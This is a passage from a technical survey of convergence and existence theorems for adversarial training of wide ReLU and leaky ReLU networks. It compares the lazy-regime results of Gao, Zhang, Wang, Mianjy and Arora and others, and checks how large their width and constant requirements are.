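Gao and colleagues proved the results for deep ReLU networks and for smooth two-layer networks, and Zhang and colleagues the one for two-layer ReLU networks. All three assume a loss that is convex and Lipschitz in the output, and the first two also require it to be smooth. With high probability over the initial weights, they guarantee

$$\min_{t}\ L_{\mathcal A}(W_t) \ \le\ \min_{W\ \text{in the neighbourhood}} L_*(W) + \tau.$$

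The table leaves out constants.

| | Deep ReLU network | Two-layer smooth network | Two-layer ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood | each layer within $R/\sqrt{m}$ | all weights together within $R$ | each unit within $R/m^{2/3}$ |
| Size of initial weights | $\sqrt{2/m}$ | 1 | $1/\sqrt{m}$ |
| Width $m$ | $R^9H^{16}/\tau^7$, and at least $d^2$ | $R^4/\tau^2$ | polynomial in $d$, $n$, $R$, $1/\tau$ |
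| Step size | $\tau/(mH^2)$ | $\tau$ | $\tau/m^{1/3}$ |
| Steps | $R^2H^2/\tau^2$ | $\sqrt{m}/\tau$ | $R^2/\tau^2$ |
| Projection | yes | no | no |

For two-layer ReLU networks, Zhang and colleagues bound the average loss over all steps, which is slightly stronger than bounding the smallest loss. None of the theorems covers the final weights in particular, but the algorithm can pick the best iterate because it computes $L_{\mathcal A}(W_t)$ at every step.

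The required width for deep networks follows from the approximate convexity. Requiring $R^{4/3}H^{5/2}/m^{1/6} \le \tau$ gives $m \ge R^8H^{15}/\tau^6$, and the slightly larger powers in the theorem absorb the logarithm. With constants set to 1, the theorem requires about $4\times10^{14}$ units per layer for three trained layers, $R = 1$ and $\tau = 0.1$. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, extra depth can only make their bound worse, because the analysis uses no property of the network except its width.

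The theorems compare the result of training with the best network in the neighbourhood, which may also have a large robust loss. A separate argument is needed to show how large $R$ must be for the neighbourhood to contain a robust network, and this value of $R$ also determines how wide the network must be.

### Logistic loss and new data

Li and Telgarsky (2023), in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, extend the approach to the robust loss on new data. They train a two-layer ReLU network with logistic loss and assume an exact attack. Instead of projecting, they stop training once the weights have moved further than $2R$ from the start, and they return the best iterate so far. For any comparison weights $Z$ within $R \ge 1$ of the start, and with the output scale in their definition set to 1, its robust training loss is at most

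$$\frac{2}{2-\eta}\left(\hat L_*(Z) + \frac{R^2}{2\eta t} + \widetilde O\Big(\frac{R^{4/3}d^{1/3}}{m^{1/6}}\Big)\right)$$

after $t$ steps of size $\eta < 2$, where $\eta \le R$. Here $\hat L_*(Z)$ is the robust loss of the network with weights $Z$ and gates frozen at the start, and the tilde hides logarithms.

The middle term shrinks like $1/t$ at a fixed step size, while the general argument leaves an error of $\eta G^2/2$. The improvement comes from the logistic loss, whose slope never exceeds the loss in absolute value. The gradients are therefore small when the loss is low, so the term $\eta^2\|\nabla L\|^2$ worsens the bound by only a constant factor.

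The bound for new data has an extra term of order $R(d + \sqrt{\varepsilon m})/\sqrt{n}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest Euclidean size of a perturbation. For this term to vanish at a fixed attack radius, the number of training examples must grow faster than the width, and the approximation by frozen gates already needs a large width. Without an attack, the dependence on $m$ disappears. Li and Telgarsky ask whether this dependence is an artefact of the proof, and point to linear regression, where extra parameters harm robust generalisation in some cases. They also leave open whether training with a weaker attack such as PGD could give a similar guarantee.

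Classification poses a further obstacle to lazy training because the logistic loss can drive the weights to infinity. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) identifies conditions under which wide networks still stay in the lazy regime, for classification and for more general losses.

### Deep networks of infinite width

Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, study adversarial training of fully connected networks of any depth. They prove that throughout any fixed training time, the difference between the network and a linearised version tends to zero as the layers become infinitely wide. The proof requires a twice-differentiable activation, which excludes ReLU, and the input dimension must also tend to infinity.

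The attack differs from the usual one as well. Because the boundary of a perturbation set is awkward in continuous time, Fu and Wang remove it. Their attacker follows the input gradient from the clean input for a fixed time $S$, at a speed $s_i(t)$ that controls the strength of the attack on example $i$ at training time $t$. For squared loss, the linearised network then has the explicit output

$$f_t(x) = f_0(x) - K(x,X)\,K^{-1}\big(I - e^{-K\,\Xi(t)}\big)\big(f_0(X) - y\big),$$

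where $X$ stands for all training inputs, $K$ is the kernel matrix on them and $\Xi(t)$ is diagonal with entries

$$\xi_i(t) = \int_0^t \exp\big(S\,s_i(u)\,\|\nabla_x f_0(x_i)\|^2\big)\,du.$$

Without an attack, $\xi_i(t) = t$ and the formula describes ordinary training. An attack makes $\xi_i(t)$ grow faster, at a rate that differs between examples and is higher where the output is more sensitive to the input. If the rate were the same for every example, adversarial training would only be ordinary training at a higher speed. If the perturbations are small enough, the exponential vanishes as $t$ goes to infinity, and the network converges to the same limit as in ordinary training. Fu and Wang call this degeneration and propose it as the main cause of robust overfitting.

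The choice of attack may partly explain this result. For squared loss, the input gradient is proportional to the prediction error, so this attack multiplies the error on the clean input by a factor and leaves unchanged any example that the network fits exactly. A network that fits the clean data perfectly therefore has zero loss under this attack, however fragile its predictions are. PGD with a random start does not have this weakness.

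Fu and Wang also treat the clocks as parameters and choose them by minimising the robust loss on held-out data, using PGD as the attack. In an experiment with 12,000 CIFAR10 images and a maximum-norm radius of $4/255$, this raised an infinitely wide five-layer network's accuracy under attack from 16.2% to 29.0%. A finite five-layer network trained adversarially reached 28.7%.

*Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) gives a related reason to stop early. It shows that, in regression with fixed input dimension, infinitely wide networks trained by gradient flow with early stopping achieve the best possible rate for the error under attack. This error diverges for the smallest-norm function that fits the training data exactly. The paper leaves finite-width networks and kernels that change during training to future work.

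## Whether a robust network exists near the initial weights

The convergence theorems are informative only if the neighbourhood of initialisation contains a robust network. Gao et al. and Zhang et al. therefore also prove by construction that some weights close to initialisation have a small robust loss on the training examples. Later work proves that some neighbourhoods contain no robust network.

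### Existence through the kernel

A kernel $K$ defines a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which consists of the sums $\sum_j c_j K(x, x_j)$ and their limits. The kernel is universal if these functions can approximate every continuous function on the sphere to any accuracy. If the perturbation sets of examples with different labels do not overlap, some continuous function equals the correct label on all of them. The space of a universal kernel therefore contains a function within $\tau$ of the correct label on every perturbation set. Gao and colleagues assume that the neural tangent kernel's space contains such a function, and note that one can verify this for many activations by showing that the kernel is universal.

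The next step turns the function into a network. Up to a small error, the function is an average over random units,

$$h(x) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)}\big[\langle c(w), x\rangle\, \sigma'(\langle w, x\rangle)\big], \qquad \|c(w)\| \le B.$$

This is the output of a pseudo-network with infinitely many units. Replacing the expectation with an average over $m$ random initial units introduces an error of order $B\sqrt{d/m}$, uniformly over the sphere. Each unit has to move by at most $B/(2\sqrt{m})$ to produce this average, so all the weights together move by at most $R = B/2$. For smooth activations, the required width is of order $R^4/\tau^2$.

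The radius $R$ depends on the data, the perturbation sets and $\tau$, but the general theorem gives no formula for it. Gao and colleagues work out the dependence on $\tau$ for one activation, the squared ReLU $\sigma(z)^2$. The width is then of order $(1/\tau)^{d+1}$, up to a logarithm and a constant that depends on the data. For MNIST, where $d = 784$, setting $\tau = 0.1$ makes $(1/\tau)^{d+1}$ equal to $10^{785}$.

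The required radius depends on the input dimension $d$ because the approximation result that Gao and colleagues use controls only the average squared error over the sphere, while an adversary looks for the worst input. Suppose the error exceeds $\tau$ at one input. Because the functions are Lipschitz, the error stays above $\tau/2$ within a distance proportional to $\tau$. This patch covers a fraction of the sphere of order $\tau^{d-1}$, so it may add as little as $\tau^{d+1}$ to the average squared error. The construction has to bring the average below that level to rule out such patches. Gao and colleagues believe that real data need a much smaller radius than their theorem requires, and ask whether low-dimensional structure in the data could reduce it.

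### A polynomial around each training point

Zhang and colleagues avoid the exponential dependence on the dimension by constructing the robust function explicitly. Their inputs have length 1 and last coordinate $1/2$, and the attack has Euclidean radius $\varepsilon$. If any two training inputs are at least $\Delta$ apart, the training set is $\gamma$-separable for every $\gamma > 0$ with

$$\gamma \le \Delta(\Delta - 2\varepsilon).$$

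Here $\gamma$ measures how well the inputs are separated, rather than the margin as in the linear case. Such a $\gamma$ exists only if $\Delta > 2\varepsilon$, which keeps the balls around different training inputs from touching.

Vectors $u$ and $v$ of length 1 satisfy $\|u - v\|^2 = 2 - 2\langle u, v\rangle$, so the distance between them determines their inner product. A perturbed copy of $x_i$ therefore has an inner product of at least $1 - \varepsilon^2/2$ with $x_i$. A perturbed copy of any other training input is at least $\Delta - \varepsilon$ away from $x_i$, so its inner product with $x_i$ is at most $1 - (\Delta - \varepsilon)^2/2$. These two bounds differ by $\Delta(\Delta - 2\varepsilon)/2$.

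Let $q$ be a polynomial in one variable that is within $\tau/(3n)$ of 1 above the upper threshold and within $\tau/(3n)$ of 0 below the lower one. The robust function is

$$f^*(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n y_i\, q(\langle x_i, x\rangle).$$

On a perturbed copy of $x_j$, the $j$-th term is close to the label $y_j$ and the others are close to zero, with a total error of at most $\tau/3$. The polynomial has a single variable regardless of the input dimension, and its degree depends only on $\gamma$, $n$ and $\tau$.

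The last step is to build $f^*$ from ReLU units near their initial weights. By a lemma of Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang, each term of $f^*$ is close to an average of random gates with bounded coefficients. Zhang and colleagues reproduce this average by giving each training example its own $m/n$ units, whose weights need to change only slightly. Because the last coordinate of every input is $1/2$, changing only a unit's last weight adds the same amount to the pseudo-network's output for every input on which the unit's gate is open. The earlier bound on flipped gates then extends the result from the pseudo-network to the real network.

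The theorem requires a width polynomial in $d$ and $(n/\tau)^{1/\gamma}$, with $R$ polynomial in $(n/\tau)^{1/\gamma}$. Together with the convergence theorem, it guarantees that adversarial training reduces the loss under the attack to $\tau$ at some step.

### The size of the constants

Random inputs in high dimensions are about $\sqrt{1.5} \approx 1.22$ apart in this setting, and Zhang and colleagues put the usual attack radius at no more than $1/20$. These values give $\gamma \approx 1.38$. The upper and lower thresholds for the inner product are then 0.999 and 0.31, which leaves plenty of room for the polynomial to rise from 0 to 1. In the general construction its degree is at most

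$$D = \frac{24}{\gamma}\ln\frac{48n}{\tau},$$

which is about 228 for $n = 1000$ and $\tau = 0.1$. The next table shows how quickly the requirements grow when training inputs lie closer together, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ throughout.

| Spacing $\Delta$ | $\gamma$ | Degree bound $D$ | $(n/\tau)^{1/\gamma}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.22 | 1.38 | 228 | $10^{2.9}$ |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1,570 | $10^{20}$ |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 15,700 | $10^{200}$ |
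| 0.11 | 0.0011 | 285,000 | $10^{3600}$ |

In a sample of 500 CIFAR10 images, Zhang and colleagues found that probably only a very small fraction have a close neighbour. One can leave those images out of the training set and count them as errors. Ordinary training needs a network width only polynomial in $1/\gamma$, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their bound does not reduce to this even as the attack radius goes to zero.

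The term "polynomial" here also covers very large powers. The bound on the coefficients of $q$ is of order $2^{6D}/\gamma$, where $2^{6D} = (48n/\tau)^{100/\gamma}$. In the first row of the table, $D = 228$, so $2^{6D}$ is about $10^{412}$.

Most of this comes from how general the construction is. In the first row, the polynomial $q(z) = z^{17}$ is good enough, and its only coefficient is 1. On perturbed copies of its own training input, it is at least 0.979. Two inputs with last coordinate $1/2$ have an inner product of at least $-1/2$, so the other 999 terms are at most $2^{-17}$ each and 0.008 together. The total error is below 0.029, within the permitted $\tau/3 = 0.033$.

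Even this polynomial requires an enormous network. Because each training example uses only its own share of the units, $R$ is at least of order $n$. The convergence proof of Zhang and colleagues requires a width of at least $(R^2/\tau)^{24}$ up to constants, which is $10^{168}$ for $R = 1000$. With the general bound on the coefficients, the required width is about $10^{20{,}000}$. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their theorem may explain the low training loss seen in practice, but at these widths it can show only that the width need not grow exponentially with the dimension.

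A lower bound from Gao and colleagues suggests how much smaller the true requirement might be. The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of points on which the class can produce every possible labelling. Gao and colleagues prove that a class needs a VC dimension of at least order $nd$ to robustly fit every labelling of any $n$ points more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. Without an attack, a VC dimension of order $n\log n$ is enough.

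The proof places $d$ points in a tiny cluster. For any labelling of these points, two disjoint balls of radius $\varepsilon$ can enclose the positive and negative points separately. A robust classifier that gives each ball a single label classifies the whole cluster correctly. With $n$ balls, the same argument covers $n/2$ clusters, or 392,000 points for $n = 1000$ and $d = 784$. A two-layer network of width $m$ has about $md$ weights, and its VC dimension is at most of order $md\log(md)$, so the argument implies that the network needs at least roughly $n$ units, up to a logarithmic factor.

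### A single gradient step against random networks

Some of the evidence against a robust network near the initial weights comes from untrained networks. Daniely and Shacham (2020) proved that gradient steps find small adversarial perturbations in random ReLU networks whose layers shrink quickly in width. Bubeck and colleagues (2021) showed that a single gradient step is enough for wide two-layer networks, and Bartlett and colleagues (2021) extended this result to more layers. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) builds on this work and proves that networks remain vulnerable after lazy training.

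If the weights $w$ of a linear model are independent standard Gaussians and the $d$-dimensional input $x$ has length 1, the output $\langle w, x\rangle$ is typically of order 1, but its gradient with respect to $x$ is $w$, whose length is about $\sqrt{d}$. Moving $x$ a distance of order $1/\sqrt{d}$ along or against the gradient, depending on the output's sign, is therefore typically enough to flip that sign.

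Wang and colleagues study the network

$$f_W(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\sum_{r=1}^m a_r\,\sigma(\langle w_r, x\rangle), \qquad a_r = \pm 1,$$

with standard Gaussian initial weights $w_r^0$ and inputs of length 1. With 784 inputs, the initial output is typically about 0.7 and its input gradient has length about 20, so the decision boundary is only about 0.036 away. Their theorem concerns all networks in which each unit satisfies $\|w_r - w_r^0\| \le C_0/\sqrt{m}$ for a constant $C_0$. For any fixed input, with high probability over the initial weights, one gradient step of length of order $1/\sqrt{d}$ changes the sign of the output of every such network. The result does not depend on how training chose the weights, so it also covers adversarial training.

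The proof follows the output along the step. Let $g = \nabla_x f_W(x)$ and suppose that $f_W(x) > 0$. A step of length $s$ against the gradient gives

$$f_W\Big(x - s\frac{g}{\|g\|}\Big) \le f_W(x) - s\Big(\|g\| - \max_{\|\delta\| \le s}\|\nabla_x f_W(x+\delta) - g\|\Big).$$

The output changes sign if $s$ times the bracket exceeds $f_W(x)$, so the proof needs three bounds:

- The output stays of order 1. Training can change each of the $m$ terms by at most $C_0/m$, and so the sum by at most $C_0$.
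- The gradient keeps a length of at least $\sqrt{d}/4$. Moving the weights changes it directly by at most $C_0$, and indirectly by flipping gates. At most order $\sqrt{m}$ of the $m$ gates at $x$ can flip, which is too few to cancel the random gradient.
- The gradient changes by much less than $\sqrt{d}$ along the step. A shift of order $1/\sqrt{d}$ in the input flips only a small share of the gates, so the network is nearly linear in the input over this distance.

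The random initial weights give the network a steep slope in the input, and training that stays close to those weights cannot flatten the slope or raise the output enough to compensate for it.

Scaling all the hidden weights by a positive number does not change the predicted sign, so the theorem also covers every rescaled version of these networks. The logistic loss often makes weights grow, but scaling them all up by the same factor does not improve robustness.

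Wang and colleagues also bound the robust error for any distribution of inputs on the sphere. If a fixed input resists the attack with probability at most $p$, the expected share of resistant inputs is also at most $p$. By Markov's inequality, this share exceeds 10% with probability at most $10p$. So with high probability, every network in the neighbourhood has a robust error of at least 0.9 at an attack radius of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, up to logarithmic factors.

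The theorem requires a width between $d^{2.4}$ and $\exp(d^{0.24})$, up to constants. If the constants are 1, no width satisfies both conditions for MNIST, because the lower limit is 8.8 million and the upper limit is 141. Both conditions can be met only when the input has around three million dimensions or more. For networks of ordinary size, the experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

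### Experiments on the allowed distance

Wang and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks to separate the digits 0 and 1 in MNIST, using images of 25 to 784 pixels. They used ordinary training and stopped as soon as any unit had moved further than $C_0/\sqrt{m}$. All the networks had a test error below 1%. The smallest gradient step that changed a prediction shrank like $1/\sqrt{d}$, as the theorem predicts. Larger values of $C_0$ made the networks more robust.

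During adversarial training, the weights were projected back into the neighbourhood after each step. With 1,000 units and $C_0 = 10$, accuracy under PGD dropped sharply when the attack radius passed about $5/\sqrt{d}$, and reached zero just above it. A rough calculation gives a similar threshold. About half the units are active on a given input, so training can raise the output by at most about $C_0/2 = 5$. An attack of radius $\varepsilon$ can lower the random part of the output by about $\varepsilon\sqrt{d/2}$, which exceeds 5 when $\varepsilon$ is larger than about $7/\sqrt{d}$.

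In another test, with 784-pixel inputs and an attack radius of 0.2, the networks became completely robust to PGD when each unit's weights could move slightly further than $25/\sqrt{m}$. Accuracy under attack fell quickly to zero as this limit was reduced. With $m = 1{,}000$ units, the distance $25/\sqrt{m}$ is less than 3% of the initial length of a unit's weight vector. A move of this size can still flip up to 57% of the gates on a given input, because a unit's argument is typically of order 1 while its weight vector has length 28.

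Wang and colleagues conclude that robustness may require going beyond the lazy regime, but their own threshold doesn't rule out robust networks within it. The threshold shrinks like $1/\sqrt{m}$, so a smaller share of gates can flip in wider networks, at most about 6% with 100,000 units. If this pattern continues, wide networks for this easy task can be both lazy and robust, provided that $C_0$ is somewhat larger than 25.

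### Why the theorems do not contradict each other

The two existence proofs and the theorem of Wang and colleagues use different scales, so the next table converts all three results to initial hidden weights of variance 1 and omits constants.

| | Wang and colleagues | Gao and colleagues, two layers | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output weights | $1/\sqrt{m}$ | $1/\sqrt{m}$, in opposite pairs | $1/m^{5/6}$ |
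| Movement of each unit | $C_0/\sqrt{m}$ | $R/\sqrt{m}$ | $R/m^{1/6}$ |
| Output before training | 1 | 0 | $1/m^{1/3}$ |
| Input gradient before training | $\sqrt{d}$ | 0 | $\sqrt{d}/m^{1/3}$ |
| Largest change in output | $C_0$ | $R$ | $R$ |
| Attack radius | $1/\sqrt{d}$ | any, if different labels stay apart | below half the spacing |

In Zhang and colleagues' setup, the small output weights shrink the random part of the network but not the part that training adds. Multiplying the output by $m^{1/3}$ leaves its sign unchanged and gives the output weights that Wang and colleagues use. The allowed movement then corresponds to $C_0 = R\,m^{1/3}$, which grows with the width, whereas the impossibility theorem requires a constant $C_0$. For a million units and $R = 1$, $C_0$ would be 100, above the threshold of 25 in the MNIST experiment.

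Gao and colleagues allow each unit to move a distance of the same order as Wang and colleagues do, so the conflict looks more direct here. Wang and colleagues suggest that the assumption of a robust function in the kernel space may be wrong, and that the remaining differences between the settings may be unimportant. However, one of these differences matters, because Gao and colleagues start with pairs of identical units whose output weights have opposite signs. The units in each pair cancel, so the initial network and its input gradient are zero everywhere. The initial network therefore lacks the large random gradient on which the impossibility proof depends. After training, the input gradient comes mainly from the learned changes, and its length need not grow like $\sqrt{d}$.

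The size of the perturbation does not explain the disagreement. The perturbations in Wang and colleagues' attack shrink as the dimension grows, so a network that resists perturbations of a fixed radius would also resist theirs.

Wang and colleagues point out that Gao and colleagues bound only the robust training error, whereas their own bound is on the test error. This does not explain why the results differ either, because the bound of 0.9 holds for any distribution of inputs on the sphere, including the uniform distribution over a training set chosen before the initial weights. Even the training examples are therefore open to attack within the neighbourhood that Wang and colleagues study.

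The theorems also take their limits in different orders. Wang and colleagues fix $C_0$ and let the dimension grow, with an upper bound on the width, whereas Gao and colleagues fix the data, and therefore the dimension, and let the width grow. Gao and colleagues' explicit width for squared ReLU, $(1/\tau)^{d+1}$, is far above Wang and colleagues' bound of $\exp(d^{0.24})$.

None of these results establishes how large $C_0$ must be for a network with independent random initial weights and outputs of order 1. Gao and colleagues' construction should still work for such a network if it multiplies the learned function by more than about $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, so that the learned function outweighs the random part. $C_0$ would then depend on the dimension and the data, and a larger neighbourhood also needs a wider network. The same concern applies to the convergence theorem for deep ReLU networks,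 whose initial outputs are also of order 1. The width required by that theorem grows like $R^9$, so increasing $R$ from 1 to 6 multiplies it by about ten million.

### New inputs and noisy labels

A network that is robust on the training examples may be useless on other inputs. The function $f^*$ of Zhang and colleagues is close to the correct label near each training input and close to zero far from all of them. In the example with 1,000 random inputs, a new random input is also about 1.22 away from every training input, so the value of $f^*$ there is at most about 0.03 in absolute value. The network that approximates $f^*$ can have an error of similar size, so the sign of its prediction may depend on that error. The existence proof therefore shows how a wide network can memorise its training set robustly, but gives no reason to expect accurate or robust predictions on new data.

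A model that fits noisy training labels exactly can still predict well on new inputs, which is called benign overfitting. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) finds that when this happens under ordinary training, the solution reached by gradient descent is vulnerable to attack. The paper analyses linear models and extends the analysis to two-layer networks in the NTK regime.

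The following example shows how a linear model can be both accurate and vulnerable. Suppose each input has a million minor features, each with variance $10^{-6}$, besides the features that determine the label. Let $u_i$ be the vector of minor features of example $i$. These vectors have length close to 1 and are nearly orthogonal. Let $\xi_i$ be the noise in the label of example $i$, with typical size $\nu$. A model can fit the noise in 1,000 examples with the weights $v = \sum_i \xi_i u_i$.

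These weights have length about $\sqrt{1000}\,\nu \approx 32\nu$. On a new input they change the prediction by only about $0.03\nu$, because each minor feature varies so little. An attack of Euclidean radius 0.05 in the direction of $v$ changes it by $1.6\nu$, 50 times as much. The test error on clean inputs depends on how much each feature naturally varies, but an adversary can move the input in any direction, even one in which inputs naturally vary little.

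### Whether trained networks stay lazy

One can test whether a network is lazy by measuring how much its kernel changes during training. *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) estimates the kernel after every epoch, for ordinary training and for three adversarial methods with maximum-norm attacks. Each estimate uses a random sample of the data, once with clean inputs and once with adversarial examples. The paper notes that earlier studies examined only the early stage of adversarial training, and shows that the kernel can change as training continues.

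A changing kernel means that the frozen-gate approximation does not describe the whole run, but the change may not be why the network became robust. The experiments also use weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, and so away from their initial values, even without an attack.

Moving the weights far from their initial values does not guarantee robustness either. Wang and colleagues cite a result of Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), who show that gradient flow is biased towards non-robust networks.

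## Proofs that let the weights move far

Once the weights can move far from their initial values, any number of gates may flip, and a model with frozen gates no longer approximates the network. A convergence proof then has to show in some other way that a gradient step at a perturbed input makes progress. Several proofs do this by restricting the activation or the data, and one of them also changes the loss that the attack maximises.

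### Progress along a fixed direction

Mianjy and Arora (2023), in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, study a two-layer network with leaky ReLU units,

$$f_W(x) = \sum_{r=1}^m a_r\,\sigma(\langle w_r, x\rangle), \qquad \sigma(z) = \max\{\alpha z, z\}, \qquad a_r = \pm\kappa,$$

with fixed output weights and $0 < \alpha \le 1$. The width $m$ is arbitrary, and so are the initial hidden weights, as long as their total length $\|W\|$ is at most some $\omega$. The adversary can move an input by a Euclidean distance of up to $\nu$. All inputs have length at most $R$, and some unit vector $v$ separates the classes with a margin larger than the attack, so $y\langle v, x\rangle \ge \gamma > \nu$ for every example. Each training step uses a new example.

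The proof follows the classical analysis of the perceptron. It gives every hidden unit a target direction, $v$ if its output weight is positive and $-v$ if it is negative, and measures the progress

$$P = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^m \mathrm{sgn}(a_r)\langle w_r, v\rangle.$$

Let $\tilde x$ be the perturbed input and $\ell'$ the slope of the logistic loss at its margin. A gradient step of size $\eta$ adds $\eta|\ell'|\,y\,a_r\,\sigma'(\langle w_r,\tilde x\rangle)\,\tilde x$ to $w_r$. The sign of $a_r$ cancels in $P$, so all units contribute in the same direction, and $P$ grows by

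$$\eta|\ell'|\,\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^m \sigma'(\langle w_r,\tilde x\rangle)\,y\langle v,\tilde x\rangle \ \ge\ \eta|\ell'|\,\alpha\kappa\sqrt m\,(\gamma-\nu).$$

The inequality uses the facts that the attack can lower the margin of $v$ by at most $\nu$ and that every unit has a slope of at least $\alpha$, whether or not it is active.

Meanwhile the weights cannot grow quickly. By Euler's identity, a step on an example with margin $z$ adds at most $2\eta|\ell'(z)|z$ plus the squared length of the step to $\|W\|^2$. For the logistic loss, $|\ell'(z)|z = z/(1+e^z)$ is below 1, so with a small enough step size the total is at most $3\eta$. After $T$ steps $\|W\|$ is therefore at most $\omega + \sqrt{3\eta T}$. Since $P$ never exceeds $\|W\|$, the average of $|\ell'|$ over the run is at most

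$$\frac{2\omega + \sqrt{3\eta T}}{\eta T\,\alpha\kappa\sqrt m\,(\gamma-\nu)},$$

which shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$. On a misclassified input $|\ell'|$ is at least $1/2$, so a small average means few mistakes on perturbed inputs.

The argument holds however the attack chose $\tilde x$. If the attack is exact, the argument bounds the robust error on new data for every $\alpha > 0$, because each step uses a new example.

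Solving for $T$ puts $\alpha^2$ in the denominator. To bring the error down to $2\tau$ (in expectation over the training examples), Mianjy and Arora need at most

$$\frac{64(R+\nu)^2\,(1+\omega\gamma\alpha\kappa\sqrt m\,\tau)}{(\gamma-\nu)^2\alpha^2\tau^2}$$

steps. For $R = 1$, $\gamma = 0.5$, $\nu = 0.25$ and $\tau = 0.05$, this is about $640{,}000/\alpha^2$ if the term for the initial weights is small. A linear network ($\alpha = 1$) needs 640,000 steps, a slope of 0.1 needs 64 million, and a slope of 0.01 needs 6.4 billion. As $\alpha$ approaches zero the bound becomes infinite.

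A theorem that allows every bounded initialisation cannot hold for ReLU. One counterexample has the inputs $(1, 0.5)$ with label $+1$ and $(1, -0.5)$ with label $-1$, an attack of radius 0.25, and hidden units that all start at $(-1, 0)$. Each unit's pre-activation is then at most $-0.75$ on every perturbed input, so a ReLU network has zero output and zero weight gradients, and training never starts. Leaky ReLU avoids this because the weights receive a gradient proportional to $\alpha$ and begin to change. Random initial weights make such a failure unlikely in a wide network, so a proof for ReLU has to use the randomness.

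The linear classifier $v$ already solves this problem, since it classifies every perturbed example correctly. Mianjy and Arora grant this objection but reply that, as far as they know, no one had guaranteed robust learning by neural networks even for such simple data, and that convergence guarantees for ordinary training of two-layer networks on separable data appeared only in 2018. This is a fair defence of the result as a statement about optimisation, but the proof gets no benefit from the hidden layer, and its bound is best at $\alpha = 1$, where the network is linear.

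### Reflecting the loss in the attack

Mianjy and Arora also want a guarantee for PGD. Even inside one activation region, where the output is linear in the input, PGD on the logistic loss maximises a convex function. They therefore let the attack maximise a different loss,

$$\ell_-(z) = -\ell(-z) = -\log(1+e^z),$$

which is the logistic loss reflected about the origin. Both losses decrease as the margin grows, so they have the same worst input, but $\ell_-$ is concave. The weight update still uses the ordinary logistic loss.

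The reflection also changes the size of the attack's steps. At a margin of 5, the absolute slope is 0.007 for the logistic loss and 0.993 for the reflected loss. PGD on the logistic loss therefore hardly moves an input that the network classifies confidently. Mianjy and Arora tested this on a network with 100 ReLU units, trained in the ordinary way to separate the digits 0 and 1 in MNIST. Under Euclidean PGD of radius 2, the error was 0.3% with the logistic loss and 25.6% with the reflected loss. One-step and iterative attacks that use only the signs of the gradient gave the same error with either loss. In adversarial training on CIFAR10, the choice of loss made little difference to the final robustness.

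The PGD proof tracks the distance from the current attack point $x^k$ to the best attack $x^*$. It compares the network with the linear function $\langle\nabla_x f_W(x^k), x\rangle$, obtained by fixing each unit's slope at its value at $x^k$. The two agree at $x^k$ because leaky ReLU is homogeneous and the network has no biases. If the linear function also misclassifies $x^*$ by a large enough margin, concavity ensures that PGD makes progress.

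The two functions can disagree at $x^*$ only through units that have their kink between $x^k$ and $x^*$. For such a unit, $\langle w_r, x^k\rangle$ and $\langle w_r, x^*\rangle$ have opposite signs, so $|\langle w_r, x^*\rangle|$ is at most $\|w_r\|\,\|x^*-x^k\|$. The frozen slope is wrong by $1-\alpha$, and the output weight has size $\kappa$. Mianjy and Arora bound the distance between the two points by $\nu$, and summing over the units gives a total disagreement of at most

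$$(1-\alpha)\kappa\nu\sum_{r=1}^m\|w_r\| \ \le\ (1-\alpha)\kappa\nu\sqrt m\,\|W\|.$$

They call $x^*$ a $\beta$-effective attack if its margin is at most $-\beta\|W\|$. If the disagreement is at most half of $\beta\|W\|$, the linear function still misclassifies $x^*$ with at least half the strength. This gives the condition

$$\beta \ge 2\nu(1-\alpha)\kappa\sqrt m.$$

Two points of a ball of radius $\nu$ can be $2\nu$ apart, however, so the argument really needs a threshold twice as large.

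When a $\beta$-effective attack exists, PGD finds a point where $|\ell'|$ is at least half its value at $x^*$, up to an error that shrinks with the number of attack steps. Together with the progress argument, this implies that a new example has a $\beta$-effective attack with probability at most $2\tau$. PGD needs at least $8\nu^2\kappa^2 m\|W\|^2/\tau$ steps per example, so larger weights require more steps. With $\kappa\sqrt m = 1$, $\nu = 0.25$, $\tau = 0.05$ and $\|W\| = 10$, the minimum is 1,000 steps.

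For $\alpha < 1/2$, no correctly classified input has a $\beta$-effective attack, so the theorem bounds nothing beyond the ordinary error. A perturbation of length $\nu$ changes the output by at most $\kappa\nu\sqrt m\,\|W\|$, so it cannot push the margin of a correctly classified input below minus this amount, and the threshold on $\beta$ is higher than this amount. The PGD guarantee adds information only if $\alpha$ exceeds $1/2$, or $3/4$ with the corrected threshold, which means the network is close to linear.

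Mianjy and Arora point out that shrinking $\kappa$ can make $\beta$ as small as desired. But this scales all outputs down by the same factor and changes no prediction, so the excluded attacks are still the same fraction of the largest possible change in output. They leave the case $\beta = 0$ open for every $\alpha < 1$. This case is hard because PGD only gets close to the best attack in finite time, and an attack that barely changes the prediction may take arbitrarily long to find.

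### Robustly fitting noisy labels

Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, drop the assumption that a perfect classifier exists and cover plain ReLU. They draw inputs from two noisy clusters,

$$x = \pm\mu + \xi,$$

where the sign is the true label and $\xi$ is random noise with independent coordinates, for example standard Gaussian. The recorded label is wrong with probability at most $\rho$, a small constant. The output weights are fixed, and the initial hidden weights come in pairs that cancel, so the network starts at zero. The initial weights are also so small that the first training step outweighs them, which takes the network out of the lazy regime at once.

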